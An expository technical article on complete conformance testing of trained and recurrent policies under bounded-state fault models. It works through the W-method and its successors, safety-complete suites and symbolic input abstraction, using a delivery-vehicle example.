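# Testing learned and recurrent AI policies under bounded-state fault models

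## What a bounded fault model assumes

Conformance testing checks whether a software or hardware system behaves as its specification requires. The tester has the specification but cannot see inside the system, so all the evidence comes from giving the system inputs and recording its outputs. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, largely for switching circuits, and took it up again in the late 1980s for communication protocols. The theory centres on the complete test suite, a finite set of tests that every correct system passes and every incorrect system fails. This guarantee depends on an assumption, made before testing starts, about which incorrect systems are possible. The set of systems that the tester assumes possible is called the fault domain. A bounded fault model is a fault domain with a limit on size or structure, most often a maximum number of internal states.

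A policy is the program that maps what a system has observed to its next action, and today it is usually a trained neural network. A recurrent policy carries an internal vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action can depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. Because nobody wrote the rules by which the hidden state changes, a guarantee from outside the policy is attractive, but the assumption behind it is hard to check.

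### Machines, specifications and tests

A Mealy machine is a finite state machine that responds to each input by producing an output and moving to a next state, both determined by the current state and the input. Formally, it consists of a finite set of inputs, a set of outputs, a finite set of states with one marked as the start, a transition function that gives the next state, and an output function.

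Take a small delivery vehicle as an example. A detector reduces each camera frame to one of two readings, c (path clear) or p (person seen), and the policy returns G (go) or S (stop). The vehicle starts in state D, and the required behaviour is this machine:

| State | On c | On p |
|---|---|---|
| D (driving) | G, stay in D | S, move to W2 |
| W2 (two clear readings still to wait) | S, move to W1 | S, stay in W2 |
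| W1 (one clear reading still to wait) | S, move to D | S, move to W2 |

After a person appears, the vehicle therefore stays put for two clear readings and moves at the third. The inputs c, p, c, c, c produce the outputs G, S, S, S, G.

This machine is the specification. The implementation is the thing under test, here the trained policy and the code around it. Two states are equivalent if they give the same outputs on every input sequence, and a sequence on which their outputs differ is a separating sequence. The input c separates D from both waiting states. W2 and W1 both return S on c, but cc separates them, since W2 gives S, S and W1 gives S, G. No two of the specification's n = 3 states are equivalent, so it is minimal. The implementation conforms if its start state is equivalent to the specification's start state.

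Only distinguishable states count towards a bound. A network may pass through millions of distinct hidden vectors, but they count as one state if no future input sequence would produce different outputs depending on which one the network started from.

A test is a finite input sequence together with the outputs the specification prescribes for it, and the implementation passes if its outputs match. Before each test, the tester resets the implementation to its start state. *Fault Model-Based Testing from State-Oriented Models* (Petrenko, 2016) divides completeness into soundness and exhaustiveness. A test suite is sound if every conforming implementation in the fault domain passes it, and exhaustive if every non-conforming one fails it. Taking the expected outputs directly from the specification guarantees soundness, so the difficulty is in achieving exhaustiveness.

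If the implementation has no more states than the specification, its faults are of two kinds. An output fault is a wrong output on some transition, and a transfer fault is a move to the wrong next state. Transfer faults are easy to miss. Suppose a trained vehicle stays in W1 when a person steps back into the path, instead of returning to W2 and restarting the count. It still outputs S, which is correct. The sequence cppccpcp exercises all six transitions of the specification and ends on the faulty one, and every output matches. Two further c readings expose the fault, because the vehicle moves off one reading early. Covering every transition is therefore not enough, and the tester must also verify the state in which each transition ended.

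### Why some bound is unavoidable

Consider a family of faulty vehicles, F_r, one for each whole number r ≥ 1. F_r behaves correctly except that after r or more consecutive p readings, the next c wrongly gives G. The vehicle would wait properly for someone who crosses quickly, but if someone stood in front of it for long enough, it would pull away at the first clear frame, even if that frame were a detector error and the person were still there.

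F_r needs a counter, so it replaces W2 with a chain of states P_1 to P_r. P_i records that the last i readings were all p, and any further p readings leave F_r in P_r. On c, every state in the chain moves to W1. The states before P_r correctly output S, but P_r outputs G instead. With D and W1, F_r has r + 2 states, which is r − 1 more than the specification. All of them are distinguishable. If i < j, then r − j further p readings followed by c produce G from P_j and S from P_i. LSTM networks, a common kind of recurrent network, can learn counters, so a trained policy could plausibly have this kind of fault.

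No finite test suite can detect every faulty machine in this family. For any finite suite, let N be the number of inputs in its longest test. The shortest sequence on which F_N goes wrong is N readings of p followed by one c, which is N + 1 inputs long, so F_N passes the whole suite and is still faulty. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) gives the general form of the argument, which is that an implementation may behave like the specification for the first N inputs and differently from then on. This holds for any finite number of tests, however the tester chooses them.

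Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence holds when the fault domain is open. Petrenko's tutorial starts from the narrower question of whether testing can exclude all faults of a predefined type. A bound on the number of states helps here because, in a machine with s states, any two states that are not equivalent differ on some sequence of at most s − 1 inputs. A specification with n states and an implementation with at most m can be treated as one machine with two possible starting states. If those starting states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs separates them. The set of all input sequences of length n + m − 1 is therefore m-complete, meaning that it detects every faulty implementation with at most m states.

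This means 2⁶ = 64 tests for the vehicle with one extra state allowed (m = 4), and 2³⁴, about 17 billion, to cover F_30, which has 32 states. Better constructions, above all the W-method, use the structure of the specification to shorten the test suite. Even so, the suite grows exponentially with the number of extra states, usually written k, where m = n + k.

The number of machines that a suite has to exclude helps explain the growth. Petrenko gives the number of Mealy machines with m states, d inputs and o outputs as (m·o) to the power m·d, counting renamed copies separately. With two inputs and two outputs, there are 46,656 machines with three states and 16,777,216 with four, about 360 times as many.

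### Combination locks and the cost of extra states

Edward Moore's 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments" (thought experiments on machines) set out the framework for such tests and included the worst case, a combination lock machine. This machine has a chain of states. The right input moves it one step along the chain, and a wrong one breaks the attempt. Its distinctive behaviour appears only at the end of the chain, so the outputs don't reveal partial progress. Yannakakis (2006) states that a tester who knows the black box is a lock with n states and d inputs, but doesn't know the combination, must try all d^(n−1) combinations. With two inputs and 21 states, that is 1,048,576 combinations.

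The lock can also sit inside an otherwise correct implementation. Gargantini's 2005 textbook chapter *Conformance Testing* describes a machine identical to its specification except that one transition leads into a chain of k extra states, and only the last transition out of the chain is wrong. To be sure of exercising that transition, the tester must apply every sequence of k + 1 inputs from the start of the chain.

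F_r is a lock of this kind whose combination is a run of p readings followed by c. A tester who suspected long runs of p would find the fault with one test. A tester who assumes only that there are at most r − 1 extra states cannot narrow the search this way, because machines of the same size could give the wrong output after any other mixture of c and p. If the vehicle takes ten readings a second, thirty p readings are three seconds of someone standing in the road, which is an ordinary event. There are 2³⁰ sequences of thirty readings, and playing them all one after another in real time would take about a hundred years. Simulation shortens this, but each further extra state doubles the time.

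Frederick Hennie made the first substantial progress on Moore's problem in 1964. *Conformance Testing*, a survey chapter by Lee and Yannakakis, summarises his results. Some specifications have a distinguishing sequence, a single input sequence to which every state responds differently. For these, Hennie built a test whose length is polynomial in the length of that sequence and the size of the machine. His tests for other machines were in general exponentially long. Both constructions assumed that faults add no states. In a passage that Vaandrager and Melse quote, Hennie wrote that further work was needed before anyone could practically design experiments "in which the number of states may increase appreciably".

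The assumption of few extra states has stayed in the literature ever since, and Vaandrager and Melse find its popularity "somewhat surprising". A tester who sees only inputs and outputs typically has no sensible way to put a small bound on the number of states, and each additional Boolean variable in the implementation may double that number. If the vehicle's software also stored whether the number of readings since start-up was odd or even, and let that bit affect later behaviour, three states could become six. Gargantini, who works within this tradition, acknowledges that the assumption that implementation and specification have equally many states may not be verifiable in practice.

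A tester can refute a bound of m states by finding m + 1 states that are pairwise distinguishable, but no finite set of passed tests can confirm the bound, because F_N has N + 2 states and passes every suite whose tests have at most N inputs. The bound has to come from knowledge of how the policy works internally or from how its engineers built it.

### The other hypotheses

Most of the criticism is aimed at the state bound, but the proofs also rely on several other premises. Two of the standard ones concern only the specification, so the tester can check them without running the policy. The specification should be minimal, which a standard algorithm can ensure, and strongly connected, meaning that every state is reachable from every other. The vehicle's specification satisfies both. The premises about the implementation are harder to ensure, and a learned policy can violate each of them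 while keeping its state count low.

A bounded fault model assumes a **reliable reset**, which returns the implementation to the same start state from any state, however faulty the implementation is. Otherwise, two tests may start from different states without the tester knowing, and their results can't be meaningfully compared. A learned policy violates this assumption when its reset clears the hidden vector but leaves other state unchanged, such as cache contents or the running averages used to rescale sensor data. Lee and Yannakakis report that for machines with an unreliable reset, the only known polynomial-time constructions are randomised, and these give a valid test with high probability rather than certainty.

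Even a reliable reset has drawbacks. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* points out that it may need human intervention each time. Resetting also splits one long run into many short ones, which may lower the chance of reaching faults in extra states. Gargantini draws the same conclusion from empirical studies. Ten thousand tests of twenty readings each, with a reset before each test, apply 200,000 inputs to the vehicle but cannot expose F_30. An unbroken run in which someone stands still for three seconds exposes it at the next clear reading.

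The fault model assumes **determinism**, meaning that the same input sequence from the same starting state always produces the same outputs. Without it, passing a test once proves little. Policies that sample their actions violate this assumption. A policy that always picks its highest-scoring action may violate it too, if the order of arithmetic on parallel hardware varies and two scores are close. The theory extends to nondeterministic machines, but it then needs another assumption, which Petrenko calls a fairness or "all weather" assumption. After repeating an input sequence some fixed number of times, the tester concludes that every possible output has appeared. This can easily be false for a sampled policy. An action with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 independent repetitions.

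**A finite input alphabet.** The constructions apply every input in every state, so the specification and implementation must share a finite list of inputs. A policy that takes in camera frames has no usable list, since even a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels allows 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ inputs. The vehicle has only two inputs because a detector converts each frame to a label before it reaches the policy, so the detector has to handle the large input space instead. If the policy receives the frames directly, two frames labelled p may lead to different hidden vectors, and the implementation then looks nondeterministic to a tester who records only labels.

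The fault model assumes a complete specification, which prescribes an output and a next state for every state and input. Developers often train a policy on a reward or on recorded examples because nobody could write down the right action for every situation, but the network still produces an action in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose the detector gains a third reading, u, for frames it cannot classify, and the specification does not cover it. Petrenko distinguishes several ways to treat such a gap. The tester may read it as an implicit rule, for instance that the machine ignores the input or reports an error. The tester may instead allow any behaviour after u. Or the input may be off limits, because the environment never supplies it or because the test would be dangerous. Where gaps remain, conformance requires agreement only on the input sequences the specification covers. The usual method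 of recognising states by their responses can then fail, since there may be no input sequence that is permitted in both of two states and distinguishes them.

**The implementation must not change during testing.** Lee and Yannakakis, as well as Gargantini, list this among the assumptions such a test requires. The guarantee combines evidence from many separate tests, all of which must examine the same machine. A policy that keeps learning while in use breaks this assumption, as does replacing a policy's weights halfway through testing. Passing half of an m-complete suite before such an update and the other half after it does not establish conformance for either version.

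## Building a test suite for at most m states

A suite of every input sequence of length n + m − 1 is complete for implementations with at most m states, but most of its tests are redundant. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found the W-method, whose suites are polynomial in the size of the specification for a fixed number k of extra states. In *Testing Software Design*, Chow (1978) limited the method to program control structures that a finite state machine can model. In the delivery vehicle, the method covers the policy's response to the readings c and p, but not the detector that produces them.

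Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the suite as a single product:

T = A · I^(≤k+1) · W

A is a state cover, a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification. I^(≤k+1) is the set of all sequences of at most k + 1 inputs, including the empty one. W is a set with at least one separating sequence for every pair of states. The dot appends every sequence on its right to every sequence on its left.

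### The construction, step by step

The tester first minimises the specification. This means grouping the states by their outputs on single inputs, then splitting any group in which the same input leads two members into different groups, and repeating until nothing splits. States that are still together at the end are equivalent, and the tester merges them. In the vehicle, c produces G in D and S in both waiting states, so the first grouping is {D} and {W2, W1}. On c, W1 moves to D while W2 moves to W1, so the second group splits and each state is in its own group. The remaining steps depend on this one because, as Fujiwara, Bochmann and colleagues point out in *Test selection based on finite state models*, a set W exists exactly when the specification is minimal.

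A breadth-first search from the start state then gives the state cover A. The empty sequence reaches D, p reaches W2 and pc reaches W1, so A = {empty, p, pc}.

Finding the separating sequences takes little extra work after minimisation, because each split records an input that caused it. For the vehicle, cc also separates D from both waiting states, so W = {cc}.

Most specifications need several sequences. Türker, Hierons and Jourdan (2021), in *Minimizing characterizing sets*, note that n − 1 are always enough but prove that deciding whether a set of a given smaller size exists is PSPACE-complete, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. A small set is still worth finding, because the whole front part of the suite runs once for each sequence in W, with a reset every time. The paper's heuristic search reduced the number of tests in W-method suites by 37.3 per cent on average.

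The last step is to join the parts. For k = 0, the middle part is the empty sequence, c or p, and the product has nine entries. Some coincide and others are prefixes of longer ones. A system that passes a test has also passed all its prefixes, so only the maximal tests need to run:

| Test | Expected outputs | Transition whose end state it verifies |
|---|---|---|
| ccc | G, G, G | D on c |
| ppcc | S, S, S, S | W2 on p |
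| pcccc | S, S, S, G, G | W1 on c |
| pcpcc | S, S, S, S, S | W1 on p |

The beginning of pcccc also verifies the two remaining transitions, D on p and W2 on c. The suite has 17 inputs in all. It finds the transfer fault that the earlier tour of all six transitions missed. With this fault, the vehicle stays in W1 when a person steps back into its path, so on pcpcc it outputs G at the last reading, where the specification requires S.

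### Why passing forces equivalence

Suppose an implementation with at most m = n + k states passes the whole suite. If the state cover A has only one sequence per state, any two sequences in A lead the specification to different states, and some sequence in W produces different outputs from those two states. The suite contains every sequence in A followed by every sequence in W, and the implementation reproduced the specification's outputs, so the n sequences in A also lead the implementation to n different states.

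That leaves at most k states unaccounted for. The implementation can reach some set of states by a sequence in A followed by at most j further inputs. If raising j by one adds no state to this set, every transition from the set leads back into it, so longer sequences add none either. The set therefore grows each time j rises until it contains every reachable state. It starts with n states and can gain at most k, so every reachable state lies within k inputs of a state reached by A. The proof uses the bound m only here, which is why Vaandrager and Melse can replace it with an assumption about distance.

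Let r be any state of the implementation, and let u be a sequence of this kind that reaches it. After u, the implementation responded to all of W exactly as the specification did. No two specification states respond alike to W, so these responses match r to exactly one specification state, f(r). The match is the same for any sequence that reaches r.

For any input x, the sequence ux lies at most k + 1 inputs beyond A, so the suite contains ux followed by every sequence in W. Passing those tests shows that r and f(r) produce the same output on x and move to matching states. The middle part has k + 1 inputs because k are needed to reach the extra states and one more is needed to test each transition out of them.

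The two start states match, because A contains the empty sequence. From a matching pair, every input produces equal outputs and leads to another matching pair. The implementation therefore agrees with the specification on every input sequence, however long, even though each test had at most a few more than k inputs.

### What one extra state changes

The vehicle F_3 moves off at the first clear reading after three or more consecutive p readings. None of the four tests for k = 0 contains three p readings in a row, so F_3 produces the expected output on all 17 inputs and passes.

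For k = 1, the maximal tests are cccc, cpcc, ppccc, pppcc, pccccc, pccpcc, pcpccc and pcppcc, with 42 inputs in all. F_3 fails on pppcc because it outputs G instead of S at the fourth reading.

The method does not guarantee this detection, because F_3 has five states, two more than the specification, and k = 1 covers only implementations with at most four. One fault within the bound adds a state X to the correct vehicle, which enters it from W1 on p. Like W2, X outputs S on both readings and moves to W1 on c, but on p it moves to D. If a person steps back into the path during the countdown and stays for two readings, this vehicle drives off at the next clear reading. It has four states and passes all four tests for k = 0, because the only test that reaches X applies c next. The test pcppcc in the suite for k = 1 detects the fault.

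In a suite for k extra states, the longest run of p readings has length k + 2, so the suite catches every F_r up to F_(k+2) but misses F_(k+3). To catch F_30 with such a suite, the tester needs k = 28 and about 1.07 billion maximal tests.

### The Wp, HSI and H methods

Later methods keep the sequences A · I^(≤k+1) and shorten the suffixes that identify the state reached. Larrauri and Bloem (2022) explain in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* that improvements usually concern these suffixes because the arbitrary sequences of length k + 1 are unavoidable.

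The Wp-method (partial W), which Fujiwara and colleagues introduced, has two phases. In the first, the tester applies all of W after every sequence in A · I^(≤k). If the implementation passes, its states fall into exactly n classes by their responses to W, so the second phase, which covers the remaining transitions, needs only the few sequences that separate the expected state from all others. Their example is a machine with three states, three inputs and W = {a, b}. Identifying one of the states takes both sequences, and identifying each of the others takes only one. The W-method gives 14 maximal tests for this machine and the Wp-method gives 10.

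The HSI-method (harmonised state identifiers) drops the phase with the full set W. It assigns each state its own set of sequences, chosen so that the sets of any two states share a sequence that separates them. The suite therefore applies the same separating sequence at any two points that should be different states. This also helps with incomplete specifications, because a shared sequence needs to be permitted only in the states that use it, while a sequence in W must be permitted in every state.

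*An Improved Conformance Testing Method* (Dorofeeva, El-Fakih and Yevtushenko, 2005) presents the H-method, which can shorten the suite further by choosing the separating sequences while building it. The generator considers pairs of tested sequences that reach different specification states. A pair can be two sequences from A, a sequence from A and an extension, or an extension and one of its own continuations. For each pair, the generator checks whether the suite already continues both with a common separating sequence, and adds one only if it doesn't. However, Vaandrager and Melse found faults outside the state bound that W, Wp and HSI suites must catch but an H suite can miss.

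| Method | What follows a sequence in A · I^(≤k+1) | What the tester computes from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| W | All of W | One set that separates every pair of states |
| Wp | All of W up to k inputs beyond A, then only the sequences for the expected state | W and a set of sequences for each state |
| HSI | Only the sequences for the expected state | A set for each state, with a shared separating sequence for every pair |
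| H | Whatever the pairs still lack | Separating sequences for every pair, and a record of the suite so far |

For the vehicle with k = 0, Wp, HSI and H all give cc, ppcc, pccc and pcpcc. These total 15 inputs instead of 17, because a single c is enough to recognise D. The saving is small because W has only one sequence. The additional knowledge these methods use concerns the specification, and none of them relaxes the assumptions about the implementation.

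### How the suite grows with extra states

With d inputs, the number of longest sequences in the W-method's product is n · d^(k+1) · |W| before duplicates and prefixes are removed, where |W| is the number of sequences in W. For the vehicle, this is 3 · 2^(k+1). The table compares the vehicle with a policy whose specification also has three states and one separating sequence, but whose detector reports ten different labels.

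| Extra states k | Two inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 12 | 300 |
| 5 | 192 | 3,000,000 |
| 10 | 6,144 | 300 billion |
| 20 | 6,291,456 | 3 × 10²¹ |

Removing tests that are prefixes of others cuts the vehicle's suite by a third, to 4,096 tests at k = 10 and 4,194,304 at k = 20. At ten readings a second, excluding resets, the suite takes about 97 minutes to run at k = 10 and about 118 days at k = 20. With ten inputs, a simulator running a million tests a second would take three and a half days at k = 10 and about 95 million years at k = 20.

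Since W may need up to n − 1 sequences, the number of tests is at most of the order of n² · d^(k+1). Larrauri and Bloem report that no later method improves on this in the worst case. The bound grows exponentially with the number of extra states, k, but only quadratically with the size of the specification, n. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a controller with 24 states and nine inputs for the seat-belt signs in an aircraft cabin. Its state cover followed by every single input gives a manageable 216 sequences. Allowing for two extra states raises that to 17,496, before any separating sequences are added.

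The number of inputs therefore deserves as much attention as the number of states. At k = 10, cutting the input labels from ten to five divides the suite's size by 2,048, while halving W divides it by two.

Knowledge of the surrounding system can also reduce the testing required. Suppose a known filter sits between the detector and the vehicle's policy and never passes on an isolated p. Tests with an isolated p are then unnecessary, and they cannot be run in the assembled system. Larrauri and Bloem use such knowledge by tracking which inputs the filter could still produce at each point of a test. This avoids testing the filter and policy together as one machine, whose state bound would be the product of the filter's states and m and would greatly increase the number of extra states. In their experiments, the method handled compositions of up to a thousand states. The resulting guarantee covers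 only the sequences the filter can produce, so replacing the filter can invalidate it.

### Testing only the safety-relevant behaviour

A safety case often does not need full equivalence. It is a nuisance if the vehicle sometimes stops on a clear road, but dangerous if it moves off in front of a person. Huang and Peleska give the example of a train that exceeds its speed limit. The reference model requires the service brake. Applying the emergency brake instead would be an acceptable deviation, but releasing the brakes would not. A tester can build a suite that rules out only the dangerous faults, and the guarantee still holds for systems with at most m states. Huang and Peleska called such suites safety-complete in earlier work.

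Huang and Peleska express an elementary requirement as a triple of a state q, an input x and a set Z of acceptable outputs. The implementation satisfies it if, after every input sequence that takes the reference model to q, its output on x belongs to Z. Several triples can be combined into one composite requirement. If the triples cover every state and input, and each Z contains only the specified output, the composite requirement is the same as full equivalence to the reference model.

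To build the suite, the tester replaces the outputs in the reference model with the sets Z, writes "any output" wherever no requirement applies, and notes which states become indistinguishable. The suite must still contain all of A · I^(≤k+1) and separate the sequences in A from one another by the original outputs. Beyond that, it only needs to separate states that differ in the simplified model.

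One rule for the vehicle is that it must output S whenever the reading is p. This rule requires the same output for p in all three states and doesn't constrain the output for c, so the simplified model has a single state. With k = 0, the tests c, pp, pcp and pccc are enough, and they use 10 inputs instead of 15. If the implementation has at most three states, passing these tests proves that it stops at every p reading.

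The faulty vehicle that stays in W1 on p also passes this suite, because it stops at every p and the rule doesn't forbid moving off too early afterwards. A stricter rule would forbid this by requiring the vehicle to stop at p and remain stopped for the next two clear readings. But all three states then remain distinct in the simplified model, so the saving disappears. The requirement determines which dangerous behaviour the suite excludes, so it needs as much scrutiny as the state bound.

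In Huang and Peleska's evaluation, suites of this kind took 20 to 60 per cent less effort than suites for full equivalence. The saving doesn't reduce the exponential factor. For the rule about p readings at k = 10, the vehicle still needs 4,096 tests, and each is only one or two inputs shorter than in the full suite.

A policy can also fail these suites without violating the requirement, so Huang and Peleska call them exhaustive rather than complete. The tests compare every output with the reference model, so a vehicle that harmlessly stops on a clear road would fail. A trained policy is likely to have many such deviations, and the tester would have to check whether each failure violates the requirement. The same paper also gives suites that a policy fails only if it violates the requirement, but these are usually larger, and Huang and Peleska recommend the exhaustive kind in practice.

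They also mention regression testing, in which the tester identifies the requirements affected by a change and repeats only their tests. Retraining a network can alter its response in any state, so the tester can't narrow the tests this way and must run the whole suite again.

### When there is no full reference model

The methods described so far need a complete reference model, but the developers of a learned policy may have only a few rules. For a delivery policy, they might have a precise rule about waiting for people but not want to prescribe its speed or route.

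Recording only part of the output sometimes solves the problem. If the tester records only whether the chosen speed is zero, and the rule determines this in every situation, then the three-state specification is a full reference model for the filtered policy. The filtered policy may also have far fewer distinguishable states than the original, because differences in route or nonzero speed no longer count. Inputs such as measured distances need further treatment. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) covers symbolic machines, which researchers have developed for such inputs.

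The rule often leaves the choice open, for example when the vehicle may stop on a clear road for any reason. The tester can then state the rule as a property of input and output sequences, usually in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "after every p, the vehicle stays stopped for two more clear readings". Huang and Peleska point out that, without a model, the formulas for realistic requirements become complicated because they can refer only to inputs and outputs, not to internal states.

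The larger drawback is the number of tests. Without prescribed outputs, the tester has no expected responses by which to recognise a state, so the argument based on A and W no longer works. A bound on the number of states still gives some guarantee. The rule can be written as a monitor, a machine with j states that reads the inputs and tracks when G is forbidden. An implementation with m states and the monitor can be in at most m · j combinations of states, so if a violation is possible, some sequence of at most m · j inputs produces one. Running every sequence of m · j inputs is therefore enough to establish whether the implementation can break the rule. The monitor for the waiting rule needs three states. With m = 4, this requires 4,096 tests of 12 inputs each, compared with eight tests in the W-suite. With m = 13, it requires about 550 billion tests, compared with 4,096 in the W-suite.

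When a policy has no reference model, it is worth writing a finite model of its behaviour around each safety rule, even if this requires hiding much of its other behaviour.

### What the tester may claim

A policy that passes a complete suite for k extra states either matches the specification on every input sequence or has at least n + k + 1 distinguishable states. For the vehicle at k = 10, passing means that the policy either conforms exactly or has at least 14 distinguishable states. This conclusion does not assume the bound on the policy's states, but it still depends on a reliable reset, deterministic behaviour, the chosen set of inputs and a policy that did not change during testing.

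Claiming conformance unconditionally requires an argument that the policy has at most n + k distinguishable states. This argument is often informal in the literature. Dorofeeva and colleagues describe guessing the bound as an intuitive process based on knowledge of the specification, the kind of implementation and its internal structure. Because hardware memory is finite, there is always a true bound on the number of states, but Peleska (2008) remarks that it is far too large for practical equivalence testing.

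Even if the policy exceeds the bound, passing the suite still has some value as evidence. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which Hübner, Huang and Peleska automatically introduced faults into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W- and Wp-methods found considerably more of these faults than conventional random testing, even when the faulty system lay outside the fault domain. However, these were conventional control programs, and the result may not carry over to trained networks.

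Passing a safety suite supports the same kind of either-or statement, but only for the named requirement. If the tester stops any of these suites early, even after 99 per cent of the tests, the results no longer support the general statement, because one of the missing tests may be the only one that exposes a fault. The results then show only that the policy gave the right outputs on the sequences that were run.

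## Reducing observations and actions to a finite test alphabet

The W-method and its successors need a short list of inputs. Suppose the delivery vehicle's policy receives the distance x to the nearest person, in metres, instead of the labels c and p. It also sets a speed instead of choosing G or S. A sensor that measures up to 50 metres in steps of one centimetre has 5,000 possible readings. With three states and one separating sequence, the W-method produces about 15,000 tests for no extra states, 75 million for one and 375 billion for two. Camera images give far more possible inputs, and real-valued distances make the list infinite.

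Continuous actions also make outputs harder to interpret. A matching speed gives the tester less information than a matching G or S, because two different rules for setting the speed can give the same value at the distance tested.

A tester can group the readings and test one from each group, but a guarantee then needs an advance assumption about where the policy's boundaries can lie, just as it needs one about the number of states. Suppose the vehicle must stop for anyone closer than 5 metres, and the tester uses the readings 2 and 20. A policy that stops only below 4.2 metres can give the right output on every sequence of these two readings, and it then passes the suite however many extra states the tester allows for. Adding more readings does not remove the problem, because with any finite set of distances, a policy's boundary may lie between 5 metres and the closest tested distance below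 it.

### Symbolic machines and representative inputs

A symbolic finite state machine has finitely many states, but each transition carries a guard, which is a condition on the input, and an output function, which computes the output from the input. With y as the speed in metres per second, the vehicle's specification becomes:

| State | If x < 5 | If x ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|
| D | y = 0, move to W2 | y = 0.1x, stay in D |
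| W2 | y = 0, stay in W2 | y = 0, move to W1 |
| W1 | y = 0, move to W2 | y = 0, move to D |

In *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska reduce testing of such a machine to testing over a finite alphabet. The tester first lists a finite set G of guards and a finite set E of output functions that the implementation may use, including faulty ones. The tester then selects a finite set of inputs that meets two requirements:

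- Wherever two guards overlap, the set contains an input that satisfies both. Each guard also counts as overlapping with itself.
- Wherever two output functions differ somewhere on such an overlap, the set contains an input from the overlap at which they differ.

Such a set is representative. For the vehicle, the tester might add the faulty guards x < 4.2 and x ≥ 4.2 and the faulty output function y = 1. The readings 2, 4.6 and 20 are then enough. The reading 4.6 exposes the policy that stops too late, because the specification requires a stop when x < 5 but the policy drives when x ≥ 4.2. The reading 10 could not replace 20, because y = 0.1x and y = 1 give the same speed at x = 10.

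The central theorem is that two machines that agree on every sequence of representative inputs agree on every input sequence. Take any input sequence and run it through both machines. At each step, the input satisfies one guard in the specification and one in the implementation, so these two guards overlap. Replace the input with a representative from that overlap, choosing one at which the two output functions differ if they differ anywhere on it. Each machine takes the same transitions as before because the same guards hold. By assumption, the machines' outputs agree on the new sequence, so the two output functions at each step agree on the whole overlap, including the original input.

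Any complete test method for finite-state machines can now generate the tests, using the representative inputs as its alphabet. The state bound m still applies, and it may exceed the number of states in the specification.

### How many inputs the construction needs

With r guards there are r(r + 1)/2 pairs, counting each guard with itself, and t output functions form t(t − 1)/2 pairs. One input for each combination is enough, so for two or more output functions a representative set needs at most r(r + 1)t(t − 1)/4 inputs. The actual number can be much smaller. The paper's example has integer inputs and six guards: x ≤ 0, x > 0, x even, x odd, x strictly between −10 and 10, and x outside that interval. With five output functions the bound is 210, but four integers suffice:

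| Input | Sign | Parity | Interval | 0 | x | x² | 2x | x + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | x ≤ 0 | odd | outside | 0 | −11 | 121 | −22 | −10 |
| −2 | x ≤ 0 | even | inside | 0 | −2 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| 7 | x > 0 | odd | inside | 0 | 7 | 49 | 14 | 8 |
| 14 | x > 0 | even | outside | 0 | 14 | 196 | 28 | 15 |

Every pair of guards that can both hold is satisfied in at least one row, and the five functions give five different values within each row. Sign, parity and interval divide the integers into eight input equivalence classes, each containing the inputs that satisfy exactly the same guards. The theorem compares only one guard from each machine at a time, so it is enough for each such pair to have an input that satisfies both guards, and four of the eight classes need no input.

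In the example's faulty implementation, one state chooses its transition by the sign of x instead of the parity of x. The input sequence 7, 14 exposes the fault. Both machines output 14 for the first input and enter the affected state. For the second input, the specification returns x = 14 because 14 is even, while the implementation returns x + 1 = 15 because 14 is positive.

Covering each guard once would not have guaranteed finding the fault. The inputs −12, −2 and 7 cover all six guards, but the even numbers among them are exactly the ones that are not positive, so no sequence of these inputs can reveal the fault.

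A constraint solver can find the representative inputs in at most 231 calls for this example, and a further selection step can discard redundant ones. The paper leaves implementation and experiments to future work, so no one has yet measured running time or suite size for realistic systems.

Redundant inputs are worth discarding because going from two readings to three increases the number of the vehicle's longest sequences at k = 10 from 6,144 to 531,441. When a class needs several inputs to separate output functions, the construction can still reduce the number of sequences. If the implementation's guards never split a class, all inputs in the class lead to the same next state, so the tester can use one input per class to reach the extra states and apply the full set only for the final transition. With four classes of three inputs each and k = 10, this divides the number of sequences by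 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

### Where the assumptions hold

The theorem covers deterministic machines whose guards and output functions depend only on the current state and input, not on stored numbers or earlier inputs. The tester must also know G, E and the state bound.

An older method by Petrenko does not fix the implementation's guards in advance, but it allows no extra states. For infinite input domains, it also requires the implementation to respond to each short sequence of specification guards with a single sequence of output functions. The vehicle that stops too late violates this condition because below 5 metres it sometimes uses y = 0 and sometimes y = 0.1x. The method therefore excludes this fault, which the reading 4.6 is meant to detect.

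For ordinary control software, the source code can show how to divide the inputs into classes. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) consider a freight train controller that receives real-valued positions, speeds and confidence values and tells the engine to brake, coast or accelerate. The guard conditions in its code yield 28 input classes. One class contains every situation in which the power is on, the track is clear, the destination is far off, the position is reliable and the train is too fast. The abstracted machine has six states, and the H-method gives about 600 tests, none longer than four inputs.

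One representative per class is enough here if the code uses the same guards as the model and adds no states. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, can check both conditions. These checks also suit the code of a supervisor, a small separate controller that overrides a policy's unsafe actions.

### The guards of a neural policy

A neural policy also has guards, but they are implicit in its weights. In a ReLU network, the most common kind, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The network therefore divides its input space into linear regions and applies one such function in each. A ReLU policy without memory is thus exactly a symbolic machine with one state, whose guards are the regions and whose output functions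 are the functions applied in them.

Two different linear output functions can agree only along a flat slice of a region, so almost any point in the region distinguishes all the functions on a finite list. If the specification's output functions are also linear, one well-chosen input for each overlap between a region and a specification guard is enough.

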